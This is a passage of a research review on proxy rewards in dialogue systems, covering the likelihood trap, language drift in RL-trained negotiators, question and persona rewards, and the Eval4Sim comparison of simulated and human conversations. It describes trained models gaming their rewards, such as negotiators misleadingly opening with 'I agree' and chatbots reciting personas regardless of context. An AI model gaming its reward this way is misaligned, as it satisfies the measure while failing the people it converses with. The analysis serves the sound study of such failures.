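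Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured where probability stops being a good guide to quality. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate GPT-2 continuations of news text with a wide range of log-probabilities. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, which they call the likelihood trap. For the study's 30-token continuations, this peak corresponds to an average probability of about one in seven per token. Examples far below the peak were nonsense, and examples far above it repeated the prompt.

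Less than 0.5% of the text the model would ordinarily generate lay above the turning point. A developer who checked the proxy on ordinary samples would therefore have found that it worked, but a search for the most probable text ends up in the region where it fails. This is an example of extremal Goodhart in which the turning point was measured, though only roughly, because the curve is based on 100 sentences.

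Zhang and colleagues then tried to avoid this problem with a sampler that discarded everything above the turning point and favoured probable text below it. Favouring probable text in this way is the exponential tilting described in the previous section, with log-probability as the reward. The sampler did worse than every standard method they compared it with. They suggest one likely reason is that a single cutoff does not suit every prompt.

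Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which worked better. At each step it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and samples from those. This removes the very rare tokens. GPT-2 overestimates their combined probability, which makes text from plain sampling less predictable than human text. Holtzman and colleagues also argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, so its perplexity can be too low as well as too high.

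### Three hand-written rewards

Li and colleagues wanted chatbots that could keep a conversation going. They first trained a model on about 80 million pairs of messages and replies from film and television subtitles. Two copies then talked to each other for up to five turns, and the researchers applied reinforcement learning with this reward for each reply a:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The term r₁ measures ease of answering. The researchers listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used the original model to calculate how likely each was to follow a. The reward is the average negative log-probability per token of these responses, so it is higher when they are less likely.

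To discourage repetition, r₂ compares a speaker's consecutive turns. The model represents each turn as a list of numbers, and r₂ is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the two lists, so r₂ keeps rising as the turns become less similar.

The coherence term, r₃, adds two log-probabilities, each divided by the length of the text it applies to. The first is the log-probability of the reply, a, given the previous two turns. The second, from a model trained in reverse, is the log-probability of the previous turn given a. The second penalises generic replies, because "I don't know" gives little clue to what the other speaker asked.

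Simulated dialogues with the new system lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for the original model and 3.40 for a version trained on the coherence term alone. This measure is close to the reward itself, since a dialogue ended when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or mostly repeated an earlier turn. Human judgments are stronger evidence that the conversations improved. Judges preferred the new system in 72% of five-turn conversations and the coherence-only version in 12%. For single replies, they preferred the new system in only 40% of cases and the coherence-only version in 36%.

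The new model also tended to end its turns with a question. To "How old are you?" it replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?" A question invites a specific answer, so it probably scores well on r₁. Li and colleagues didn't count the questions or compare them with the subtitles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model asked more than people do.

Some dialogues repeated the same exchange. In one, a speaker would ask the other's age, the other would answer "Twelve. What's your name?" and the first would reply "Daniel". They kept repeating this until both had claimed to be a twelve-year-old called Daniel. Each speaker's consecutive turns were different, so the repetition penalty r₂ had little to penalise. The model also sometimes changed to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues link this to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. They conclude that a hand-written reward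 cannot cover everything that matters in a conversation.

*Learning as Conversation* (2022) trained a teaching bot to convey information from a document. Rewarding only the amount of information covered made the bot so incoherent that it performed worse overall than the system it was meant to improve. Adding a reward for coherence reduced coverage somewhat but made the conversations better than the original system's.

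### Negotiators and language drift

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) rewarded only the outcome of a conversation, whereas the rewards in Li's experiment described its language. Two negotiators divided a few books, hats and balls, and each had a different, private set of point values for the items. The whole collection was worth 10 points to either side, and failing to agree earned nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 such negotiations between people, trained a model to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the points it won.

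When both negotiators learned at the same time, their messages diverged from human language. Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate* describes them as developing their own language for negotiating. Researchers now call this language drift. The reward depends on the deal, so any wording that both negotiators interpret the same way works as well as English. If one starts using a phrase oddly, the other can adapt to it, and the reward gives them no reason to return to normal usage. Lewis and colleagues report the drift but give no figures for its size.

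They used two safeguards. They trained only one negotiator, against a fixed copy of the imitation model, so that its messages had to work on a partner that had learned from people. They also interleaved supervised fine-tuning, with one update on a batch of human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. Where wording doesn't affect the deal, reinforcement learning doesn't consistently favour any phrasing, so the human examples determine it. Where wording does affect the deal, the two kinds of update compete, and the result depends on the frequency and size of each. Unlike a KL penalty, the supervised updates pull the model towards human data.

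With both safeguards, the drift was small. Perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The experiment doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

Training against the fixed partner caused a different problem, because the gains did not carry over to people. The trained negotiator averaged 7.1 points to the partner's 4.2, but only 4.3 against people, less than the 4.7 the imitation model averaged without reinforcement learning. People walked away more often, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 76.5% with the imitation model to 67.3%. A stronger version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message. It averaged 8.3 points against the fixed partner but 4.6 against people, who agreed to a deal only 57.2% of the time.

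Lewis and colleagues explain that these negotiators often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, many of whom preferred zero points to giving in. The planning version also tended to begin messages with "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. In the human data, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end of a negotiation, so the model may have learned that they lead to acceptance. This is likely a case of causal Goodhart, because the phrase accompanies agreement without causing it.

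*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested another way to prevent drift, adding a language model's log-likelihood to the reward in a game where systems had to translate for each other. This preserved some grammar but not the meaning of words. The log-likelihood was a proxy for natural language, and optimising it made the systems overuse common grammatical words, an error much like the likelihood trap.

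Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copy a model, train the copy on the task, then have the original imitate the copy's output. In their experiments, this reduced drift and improved performance on the task. Another approach separates what to say from how to say it. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) applies reinforcement learning only to broad moves, such as making an offer, and leaves the wording to a separate generator. This avoided the ungrammatical and repetitive messages of earlier systems. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, similarly separate meaning from wording, but within a single neural network.

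### Sentiment, laughter and questions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) based the bot's reward mostly on users' reactions. The reward combined seven scores with roughly equal weights. Five depended on the user: positive sentiment, improving sentiment, conversation length, number of words typed and laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha". The other two measured how similar the bot's reply was to the user's message and whether the bot asked questions. A question word earned 0.5 and a question mark another 0.5, so the bot could earn the full question score whatever the user did.

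The bots learned from a fixed log of 14,232 message-and-reply pairs, then chatted with 90 crowdworkers, who rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Some bots were trained with a KL penalty, which kept them close to a model trained on human conversation. The bot trained without one asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Its five ratings added up to 11.9 out of 35, compared with 14.0 for a comparable bot with the penalty.

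Reward hacking may not be the only reason for the difference. A bot that learns from a fixed log cannot try out new replies, so it tends to overestimate the value of replies that are rare in the log. The penalty also reduces this error. The comparison used the combined reward, so it doesn't show how a bot would behave if it were rewarded for questions or sentiment alone, without the penalty.

Jaques and colleagues trained bots on single rewards, but always with the penalty. The sentiment bot had the highest total rating at 15.4, followed by the question bot at 14.7, each with a margin of error of about 1.5. The bot rewarded for similarity to the user's message had the lowest, at 12.4.

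The penalty prevented most of the damage, and the rewards mainly made the penalised bots more polite, cheerful and supportive. The bot trained to make users laugh was the most cheerful and supportive. Users reacted more positively to the penalised bots than to the model they started from, but did not rate their quality higher.

### How many questions people like

These experiments mostly compared one optimised system with another. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) instead varied particular features in steps and included human conversations for comparison. It used PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers with assigned personas get to know each other. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions of a chatbot, for six turns at a time, and rated it on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 4.

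The researchers controlled how often the model produced questions by training it on examples labelled with a target frequency, then choosing one frequency for the whole conversation. The model could still vary the timing of questions to suit the conversation. In the table, engagingness is how much people enjoyed the conversation, and humanness is how strongly they believed their partner was human. The researchers adjusted the scores for strict and lenient raters.

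| Turns containing a question | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 2.46 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 2.40 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.19 |
| Human conversations (28.8%) | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Engagingness peaked at a question rate of 65.7%, more than twice the human rate. At that setting, the chatbot was almost as enjoyable as a person but much less convincing as one. Its humanness score was slightly lower than at the two lowest question rates, so the best-liked dialogue was not the most human. The exact position of the peak is less certain because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1. See and colleagues warn that a task about getting to know someone may make people unusually tolerant of questions. Only 11.9% of raters thought the chatbot asked too many questions when it asked one in nearly every turn.

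Engagingness peaked when specificity, which the researchers measured by word rarity on a scale from 0 to 1, matched the human level of 0.212 rather than exceeding it. Raising rarity to 0.40 produced a lot of nonsense and reduced engagingness from 2.96 to 2.39. Engagingness also fell, from 2.97 to 2.06, as the average similarity of replies to the partner's last message rose from 0.14 to 0.73. The human average was 0.17. The strongest settings tended to produce lists of related words, such as types of coffee.

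Repetition had the largest effect, and it directly shows how maximising likelihood affects dialogue. With the chatbot's original beam search, 46.9% of its word pairs had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 4.7% for people. It also asked a question in 81% of its turns, often a generic one about the partner's taste in music. Reducing the repetition to 0.75%, well below the human level, raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.93 and humanness from 1.71 to 2.43. A version that matched the human repetition rate scored only 2.27 for humanness. People may notice a chatbot's repetitions more than a person's, but the result suggests that humanness ratings are themselves an imperfect measure of how closely a chatbot's conversation matches people's.

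### Current systems

Current chat systems usually sample from far larger models, and their developers rely more on learned rewards than on hand-written formulas. Endless loops and ungrammatical questions are now much rarer, but systems can still ask questions in unusual ways. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) studied an LLM-based interviewer that was told to ask one question at a time. The interviewer asked two or more in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, and people often answered only the first.

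*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask for clarification when an expression is ambiguous, while LLMs that reason before answering ask more readily. Extra questions may be useful in an assistant, but they would be unrealistic in a simulated user. Both studies describe behaviour rather than test training methods, so they don't show whether a reward caused that behaviour.

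## Entailment and persona mention as training targets

Most research on persona consistency uses PersonaChat, a task in which speakers with assigned personas get to know each other. Chatbots trained on it often contradicted their personas, so researchers began to reward replies that entailed a persona sentence. This reduced contradictions, but it also rewarded chatbots for reciting their personas.

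### PersonaChat and its contradictions

For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. Other workers, paired at random, played these personas for six to eight turns each, which produced 10,907 dialogues. In an early trial, the workers talked about their own personas too much, so the researchers told them to both ask and answer questions. The researchers also used string matching to block messages that copied the persona.

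Giving a chatbot its assigned persona made the persona easier to recognise but did not make the chatbot more enjoyable to talk to. When the best model wasn't given its persona, its conversation partners could tell that persona from a random one 59% of the time, which is little better than guessing. When it was, they succeeded 81% of the time, but their average engagingness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.50 out of 5. The consistency rating rose only from 3.36 to 3.44, while people playing personas scored 4.36.

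These models learned by imitating human replies. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020) point out in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* that this training penalises a contradiction no more than an unusual synonym. For example, a chatbot whose persona was 40 years old said "i'm 50 years old", probably because similar lines appeared in its training data.

In ConvAI2, a 2018 competition, chatbots played PersonaChat personas in conversations with people. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) describe contradictions as particularly jarring, as when a self-described professional runner later says "i'm not very athletic".

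### Filtering out contradictions

In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), Welleck, Weston and colleagues used an NLI model to catch these errors. They first needed suitable training data, because a model trained on sentence pairs from image captions labelled only 47% of their dialogue pairs correctly.

Crowdworkers summarised each persona sentence as a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog). If a speaker with that persona sentence said something that contained the triple's last item or closely resembled the sentence, a program attached the triple to that utterance. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. They counted as a contradiction if their triples clashed, as with liking and disliking the same thing, or if they gave different numbers of sisters. Neutral pairs included greetings and unrelated facts. The resulting dataset, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 training pairs.

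The dataset's labels don't follow strict logic. "I'm a lawyer" is labelled as contradicting "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both, and a remark about chess tournaments is labelled as entailing "i like to play chess". When three people labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, a majority agreed with the dataset's label for 75% of them.

Welleck and colleagues applied the NLI model to a chatbot that ranks existing human replies and picks the best. They adjusted the score sᵢ of each candidate reply as follows:

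sᵢ′ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

s₁ and sₖ are the original scores of the first and k-th candidates, and cᵢ is the NLI model's highest confidence that the reply contradicts a persona sentence, or zero if it finds no contradiction. With the values they used, λ = 1 and k = 10, a top candidate that certainly contradicts the persona drops to about tenth place. A reply that entails the persona gets no bonus over a neutral one.

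In a test on statements about possessions, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. In live conversations, human partners found contradictions in 16% of turns, down from 25%, after adjustment for differences between raters. They marked 35% of turns as consistent with the persona, up from 27%, but did not rate how natural or enjoyable the conversations were.

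### From filter to reward

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, turned the NLI model's output into a reward for a chatbot that writes its own replies:

R = 0.4N + 0.6(E − C)

E is the NLI model's highest confidence that the reply entails any persona sentence, and C is its highest confidence that the reply contradicts one. N, which is meant to keep replies natural, is a score between 0 and 1 from a discriminator that keeps learning as the chatbot changes. Song and colleagues also mixed in supervised updates on human replies.

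The table shows the effect of each part of the reward. The labels come from a different NLI model than the one used in training. Variety is the proportion of distinct word pairs in the replies, and lower perplexity is better.

| | Entailment | Contradiction | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 48.0% | 1.2% | – | – |
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 | 8.2% |
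| Consistency reward only | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 | 5.2% |
| Consistency and naturalness | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 | 12.8% |

Training on consistency alone reduced contradictions but made replies less varied and worsened perplexity. Adding the discriminator reversed this damage and also improved consistency. Five judges gave the full system's replies an average quality of 1.20 out of 2, compared with 1.12 for the best competing system. This rating partly measures consistency, since contradictory replies scored zero. When the judges rated consistency separately, they found no significant difference, because they considered most replies neutral.

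Even after training, the chatbot's entailment rate was less than half the human rate, so raising it moved the chatbot towards the human distribution. The experiment did not test what happens above the human rate.

Mesgar and colleagues used a similar consistency reward, but averaged it over all the persona sentences and gave contradictions double weight. Consistency made up 40% of the total reward. The rest was for similarity to the partner's last message (16%), likelihood under a language model (22%) and avoiding immediate word repetition (22%). Seven judges labelled 52.7% of replies from the chatbot trained with this reward as consistent, up from 43.7% with supervised training alone, and 14.0% as contradictory, down from 17.7%. Their rating for coherence and fluency rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5.

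These ratings did not measure whether a person would have said the same thing. When asked "want to be friends?", the trained chatbot replied, "sure, i am 40, i can tell you about myself". When a partner talked about cooking, it said, "i love to cook, i have 2 dogs". Mesgar and colleagues present both replies as successes. The replies do succeed by the standard of consistency, but they are odd as imitations of a person.

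### A nonsense reply that won on word overlap

Mesgar and colleagues chose the weights in their reward using another proxy, F1, which measures word overlap between a generated reply and the human reply. It combines the share of words in the generated reply that appear in the human reply with the share of words in the human reply that appear in the generated one.

During ConvAI2, Dinan and colleagues found that always answering "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6 on this measure, while the best competing system scored 19.5. The organisers made the string from common words in the training data, so it overlaps a little with almost any reply. It scored 20.5 on the competition's validation set, where Mesgar's trained chatbot later scored 17.8.

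No competitor submitted the string, so it shows a weakness in the measure rather than the behaviour of a trained system. F1 may still help to compare systems that already write sensible English. But if F1 were the only reward, nonsense would score higher than a good reply that used different words.

### How reciting a persona earns the reward

In this example, the persona is again "I am a teacher. I have two cats." and the chat partner writes, "my dad's in hospital so i might be slow to reply". The table scores three possible replies using invented but plausible NLI confidences. The filter penalty is cᵢ in Welleck's formula.

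| Reply | Entailment (E) | Contradiction (C) | Reward (E − C) | Filter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "oh no, hope he's ok. no rush" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "I am a teacher and I have two cats." | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "Sorry to hear that. I've never had a pet." | 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.94 | 0.95 |

The recital receives almost the maximum reward whatever the partner wrote, because the NLI model compares the reply only with the persona. The sympathetic reply receives almost none because it is neutral towards the persona. Welleck's filter treats these two replies equally and penalises only the contradiction.

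Song's discriminator doesn't necessarily prevent the exploit. Even if it gives the sympathetic reply a probability of 1 of being written by a person and the recital a probability of 0, the total reward is about 0.41 for the sympathetic reply and 0.59 for the recital. The probabilities would probably be less extreme, since the discriminator's input doesn't include the partner's message, and plenty of people in PersonaChat say they are teachers or have cats.

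Mesgar and colleagues average over persona sentences, which rewards reciting as many of them as possible. The C score, a measure of consistency from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (2019), does the same. It adds 1 for each persona sentence that a reply entails and subtracts 1 for each that it contradicts, so the recital scores 2 and the sympathetic reply scores 0.

Mesgar and colleagues recognised that a chatbot could maximise the consistency term just by repeating persona facts. They report that rewarding coherence with the partner's message was crucial for limiting the damage to quality. However, training may not find an exploit even if it would score highly. Song's chatbot still entailed its persona in only 19% of replies, perhaps because the supervised updates kept it close to its starting point.

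### Fixation in trained chatbots

Dinan and colleagues often saw ConvAI2 chatbots repeat persona sentences almost word for word, though they did not count the copied sentences. People identified the persona of one system 93% of the time but gave it only 1.6 out of 4 for engagingness. They identified human players' personas 96% of the time and gave those players 3.48, so a recognisable persona is compatible with good conversation. The copying can't be attributed to an NLI reward, since it appeared in systems that had mostly learned from example conversations.

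Shea and Yu (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained BlenderBot 3, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, on about 42,000 human-written replies. The reward was +1 for a reply that entailed a persona sentence and −1 for one that contradicted it, according to the Dialogue NLI labels. They left out neutral replies. They did not reward naturalness separately, reasoning that fluent human examples would keep the chatbot fluent.

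The study compared two training methods. GOLD multiplies each update by the probability the model currently assigns to the reply, so likelier replies have more influence. VaRMI, which the study introduced, does this only for contradictions and gives every entailing reply full weight. Thirty people talked to each version of the chatbot for at least seven turns and then rated it from 1 to 5.

| | Persona consistency | Conversation quality |
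|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

GOLD produced the most consistent chatbot, but its conversations were the worst. Users complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead, and some found it almost scripted. When a user asked a GOLD chatbot playing a Catholic nurse who loves pizza how often it went to confession, it answered, "Every time i eat pizza." Another answered a greeting with "I am jordan, veterinarian and I love drama books and video games!" That reply covers three persona sentences, so its C score would be 3 if the NLI model detected them all, while "Good thanks, you?" would score 0.

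The ratings are less conclusive than the complaints. The fall in quality from 3.20 to 2.77 could be chance, because individual scores varied so much that it is only about 1.5 standard errors. The reward also may not be the only cause. GOLD made the model less likely to produce both kinds of held-out human replies, including those that entailed the persona, so it may have damaged the model's language more generally.

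VaRMI improved both averages but did not eliminate fixation. A VaRMI chatbot whose persona loved ice cream replied "What color is the ice cream?" when asked what colour to wear to a party.

An automatic test did not distinguish the two methods. When the models ranked candidate replies, GOLD ranked a contradiction first 19.9% of the time and VaRMI 20.3%, compared with 30.6% for the original chatbot. The correct answer always entailed the persona, so neutral replies counted as errors. Shea and Yu suggest that the best level of consistency may be closer to VaRMI's than to GOLD's, and may depend on the type of conversation. This supports using a two-sided score, which would penalise both too little and too much consistency.

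*Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (2021) reports a similar trade-off with a different target. Training a chatbot partly to reconstruct the persona from the dialogue made it more consistent but somewhat less fluent.

### How often people reveal a persona

The human figure in Song's table, 48%, is an NLI model's estimate of how often people in PersonaChat say something that entails their persona. Most of the remaining replies are neutral, including many greetings and questions. The rate is probably higher than in ordinary conversation, because the task required people to play a persona and get acquainted within a few minutes.

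Annotators for *BoB* (2021), a study of persona-based chatbots, found that only 1% of randomly chosen social media replies related to the speaker's persona, compared with 28% in a test set chosen to include more such replies. These figures are not strictly comparable with PersonaChat's, since social media profiles often contain less information. The profiles in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) give only gender, location and interests.

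Zheng and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned on data like PersonaChat learn to display their persona in every response. A simulator that matched PersonaChat perfectly could therefore still talk about itself far too much when playing a customer or a patient. Their model uses a weight between 0 and 1 to control how much the persona influences each reply. During training, a small network sets the weight according to the conversation so far, and developers can adjust it when they use the model. This allows the persona to have little effect on replies unrelated to it.

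### Reducing contradictions without rewarding recitals

Entailment rewards did reduce contradictions in the experiments by Song, Mesgar and Shea, and people dislike contradictions. The original BlenderBot 3 was the only version in Shea and Yu's study that drew several complaints about failing to represent its persona. When asked why a professional musician couldn't play well, it said, "My parents were police officers, so I never learned how to play instruments."

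A penalty for contradictions doesn't require a bonus for entailment. People in PersonaChat contradict their personas in only about 1% of replies, so pushing contradictions towards zero takes a chatbot only slightly below the human rate, whereas pushing entailment towards 100% would take it far above the human rate of 48%. Welleck's filter reduced contradictions without any bonus for entailment. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted replies, also treats entailing and neutral replies as equally good. Shea and Yu consider this a weakness, but it is an advantage if the goal is to sound human.

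Penalising only contradictions does not discourage generic replies such as "I don't know", which never contradict a persona. Mesgar and colleagues note that the entailment bonus does discourage them. A two-sided target for entailment could do the same without encouraging the chatbot to recite its persona. None of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same chatbot, so the argument for penalising only contradictions is still untested.

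### Persona overuse in recent work

Current language models write far better dialogue than these chatbots, but researchers still use one-sided measures of consistency. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) calls the C score widely used, and *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses it alongside human ratings of fluency, coherence and consistency. *MoCoRP* (2025) still builds on NLI relations between personas and replies, while *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards consistency as rated by an LLM judge.

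Other recent studies treat overuse as a problem in itself. Bao and colleagues found that every set of simulated conversations they tested had more entailment and fewer neutral turns than human conversations. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) measures overuse separately from consistency in models including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1. It distinguishes turns that call for the persona from turns that do not, and varies how much of the persona the model receives. This can reveal a model that mentions its persona's cats when nobody has brought up pets, which an average over all turns could hide.

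Simulators can also exaggerate a persona's style. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) described eight customer personas by how often they should use features such as hedges, polite phrases and filler words. Compared with ordinary descriptions of character, these instructions made most of the tested models follow the intended styles more closely and made the personas easier to tell apart. But when the researchers read the conversations, the simulated customers that followed a style did not always sound natural.

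The adherence measure cannot detect exaggeration, because it checks only whether personas that should use a feature more than others do so. A simulator that used ten times too many filler words for every persona could still get a perfect score.

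## Eval4Sim: ten simulated corpora measured against human conversation

Bao and colleagues designed *EVAL4SIM* to detect exaggeration. Its scores are two-sided, so a simulator loses points for revealing its persona either more or less clearly than people do. They released the framework in March 2026 and revised it for CIKM 2026, a conference on information and knowledge management.

Bao and colleagues compared ten simulated corpora with PersonaChat, their human reference corpus. They created eight of the ten by prompting open models to write conversations for PersonaChat's personas. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model wrote five sets of conversations, and the results are averages over the five.

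The other two corpora are older. Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced both in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*. They had one LLM write conversations and a panel of LLM judges choose the best, a method they call Generator-Critic. Synthetic-Persona-Chat (SPC) uses PersonaChat's personas, and SPC-New uses LLM-written personas.

### Three distances from PersonaChat

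Adherence measures how easily a search program can find a conversation from the persona of one of its speakers. The program, ColBERT, compares texts by meaning. Given a persona and a pool of conversations, only one of which involves that persona, it ranks the conversations using only the target speaker's turns. The score is 1 if the right conversation comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score over many personas is called the mean reciprocal rank.

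Bao and colleagues repeated this with 13 pool sizes, adding between 1 and 1,000 unrelated conversations. On PersonaChat, the mean reciprocal rank falls from nearly 1 in the smallest pools to about 0.35 in the largest. They compare this human curve with each simulator's curve:

Adherence similarity = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / max(Σ wᵢaᵢ², Σ wᵢbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the human value at pool size i, bᵢ is the simulator's value, and wᵢ allows for uneven gaps between pool sizes. The result is 1 only if the two curves are identical. A simulator scores 0.8 if its values are all 20% below the human ones or all 25% above them.

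Consistency is how well a program can tell speakers apart by their style. Bao and colleagues cut each speaker's text in half and train a verifier to judge whether two passages come from the same speaker. The verifier compares how often each passage uses particular four-character sequences, which reflect spelling habits and favourite words. The raw score, s, averages five measures of its performance. With h as the human score, 0.578, the similarity is:

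Similarity = 1 − |s − h| / h

Naturalness uses the same similarity formula, but its raw score comes from an NLI model:

N = 0.6 CS + 0.2 (1 − PCR) + 0.2 (1 − SCR)

The coherence score (CS) is an average over consecutive turns, with entailment scored as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. PCR is the rate at which speakers contradict their personas, and SCR is the rate at which they contradict their own last five turns. Bao and colleagues chose the original three weights through pilot checks and found that small changes to them did not affect the ranking. The revised version changes the weights to 0.565, 0.126 and 0.309.

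### Results

The overall score is the plain average of the three similarities. These are the first version's results:

| | Adherence | Consistency | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.948 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.912 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.883 | 0.926 |
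| Gemma 3 27B | 0.970 | 0.874 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.840 | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.895 |
| SPC | 0.811 | 0.955 | 0.897 | 0.888 |
| SPC-New | 0.837 | 0.953 | 0.864 | 0.885 |

With the revised weights, Qwen3 30B still comes first, at 0.951. No simulator is close to people on every measure. Qwen3 14B ranks first on consistency but ninth on naturalness, and Gemma 3 12B ranks first on adherence but eighth on consistency.

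Two-sided scoring changes some rankings substantially. Qwen3 1.7B has the highest raw consistency, 0.625, so a one-sided score would rank it first. Because this is above the human score of 0.578, its similarity is only 0.919, which ranks fifth. SPC-New has the highest raw naturalness, 0.828 against 0.729 for people, and therefore ranks last for similarity on naturalness.

The consistency results deserve little weight, however. One of the five measures, AUC, is the probability that the verifier rates two passages by one speaker as more alike than two passages by different speakers. Guessing would give 0.5. The verifier scored 0.442 on PersonaChat, so it could not tell the human speakers apart. On Gemma 3 1B it scored 0.071, so it nearly always rated passages by different speakers as more alike. Bao and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is splitting each conversation at its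 midpoint, since the opening half may resemble other openings more than it resembles its own second half.

For five of the ten corpora, the three measures based on the verifier's yes-or-no answers exactly match the scores it would get by answering "same speaker" every time. Most of the differences in consistency therefore come from AUC values that are hard to interpret. With consistency excluded, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B tie at about 0.97, and the two Generator-Critic corpora still rank last.

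### More entailment than in human conversation

The clearest finding concerns the NLI labels for consecutive turns, which the first version of the paper reports in full:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 15.7% | 79.6% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.7% | 70.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.2% | 73.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.5% | 66.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.9% | 73.2% | 1.7% |
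| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 70.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.1% | 69.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.5% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| SPC | 39.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| SPC-New | 45.8% | 51.9% | 2.3% |

Every simulated corpus has more entailment and fewer neutral turns than human conversation. Some rows don't add up to 100%, and Qwen3 1.7B's is almost eight points short. The coherence scores imply that the missing turns are entailment, which would raise that model's entailment to about 31%. Correcting the rows would strengthen the finding.

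The pattern also holds for other human conversations. Bao and colleagues labelled 1,439 casual dialogues from three other datasets and found 17% entailment, 81% neutral and 2% contradiction. This gives a coherence score of about 0.575, compared with 0.555 for PersonaChat and 0.601 for Qwen3 30B, the closest simulator. Qwen3 30B is thus a little more than twice as far from PersonaChat as these dialogues are. The simulators' lower rate of contradiction is a less reliable difference, because the 2% in these dialogues is within the simulators' range.

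Bao and colleagues' NLI model learned from Dialogue NLI, which loosely labels two sentences as entailment if they express the same fact about "I". If one speaker says "I love skiing" and the other replies "I love skiing too", the model would probably label the reply as entailment, although one person's love of skiing doesn't imply the other's. High entailment may therefore mean that the speakers keep agreeing with or repeating each other rather than reasoning logically.

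The naturalness score understates these differences. Entailment is almost three times as common in SPC-New as in PersonaChat, but SPC-New still scores 0.864, compared with 0.960 for Qwen3 30B. Its score stays high because a change from neutral to entailment adds only half a point to a turn's coherence and the contradiction rates barely differ. The KL divergence from the human label shares to the simulated ones separates the corpora more clearly, at about 0.21 for SPC-New and 0.02 for Qwen3 30B.

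Model size doesn't explain the differences in entailment. Qwen3 14B has nearly twice as much entailment as Qwen3 30B, but Gemma 3 27B has more than Gemma 3 1B. For adherence, though, the larger models in each family tend to be closer to people.

### How Synthetic-Persona-Chat came to agree with itself

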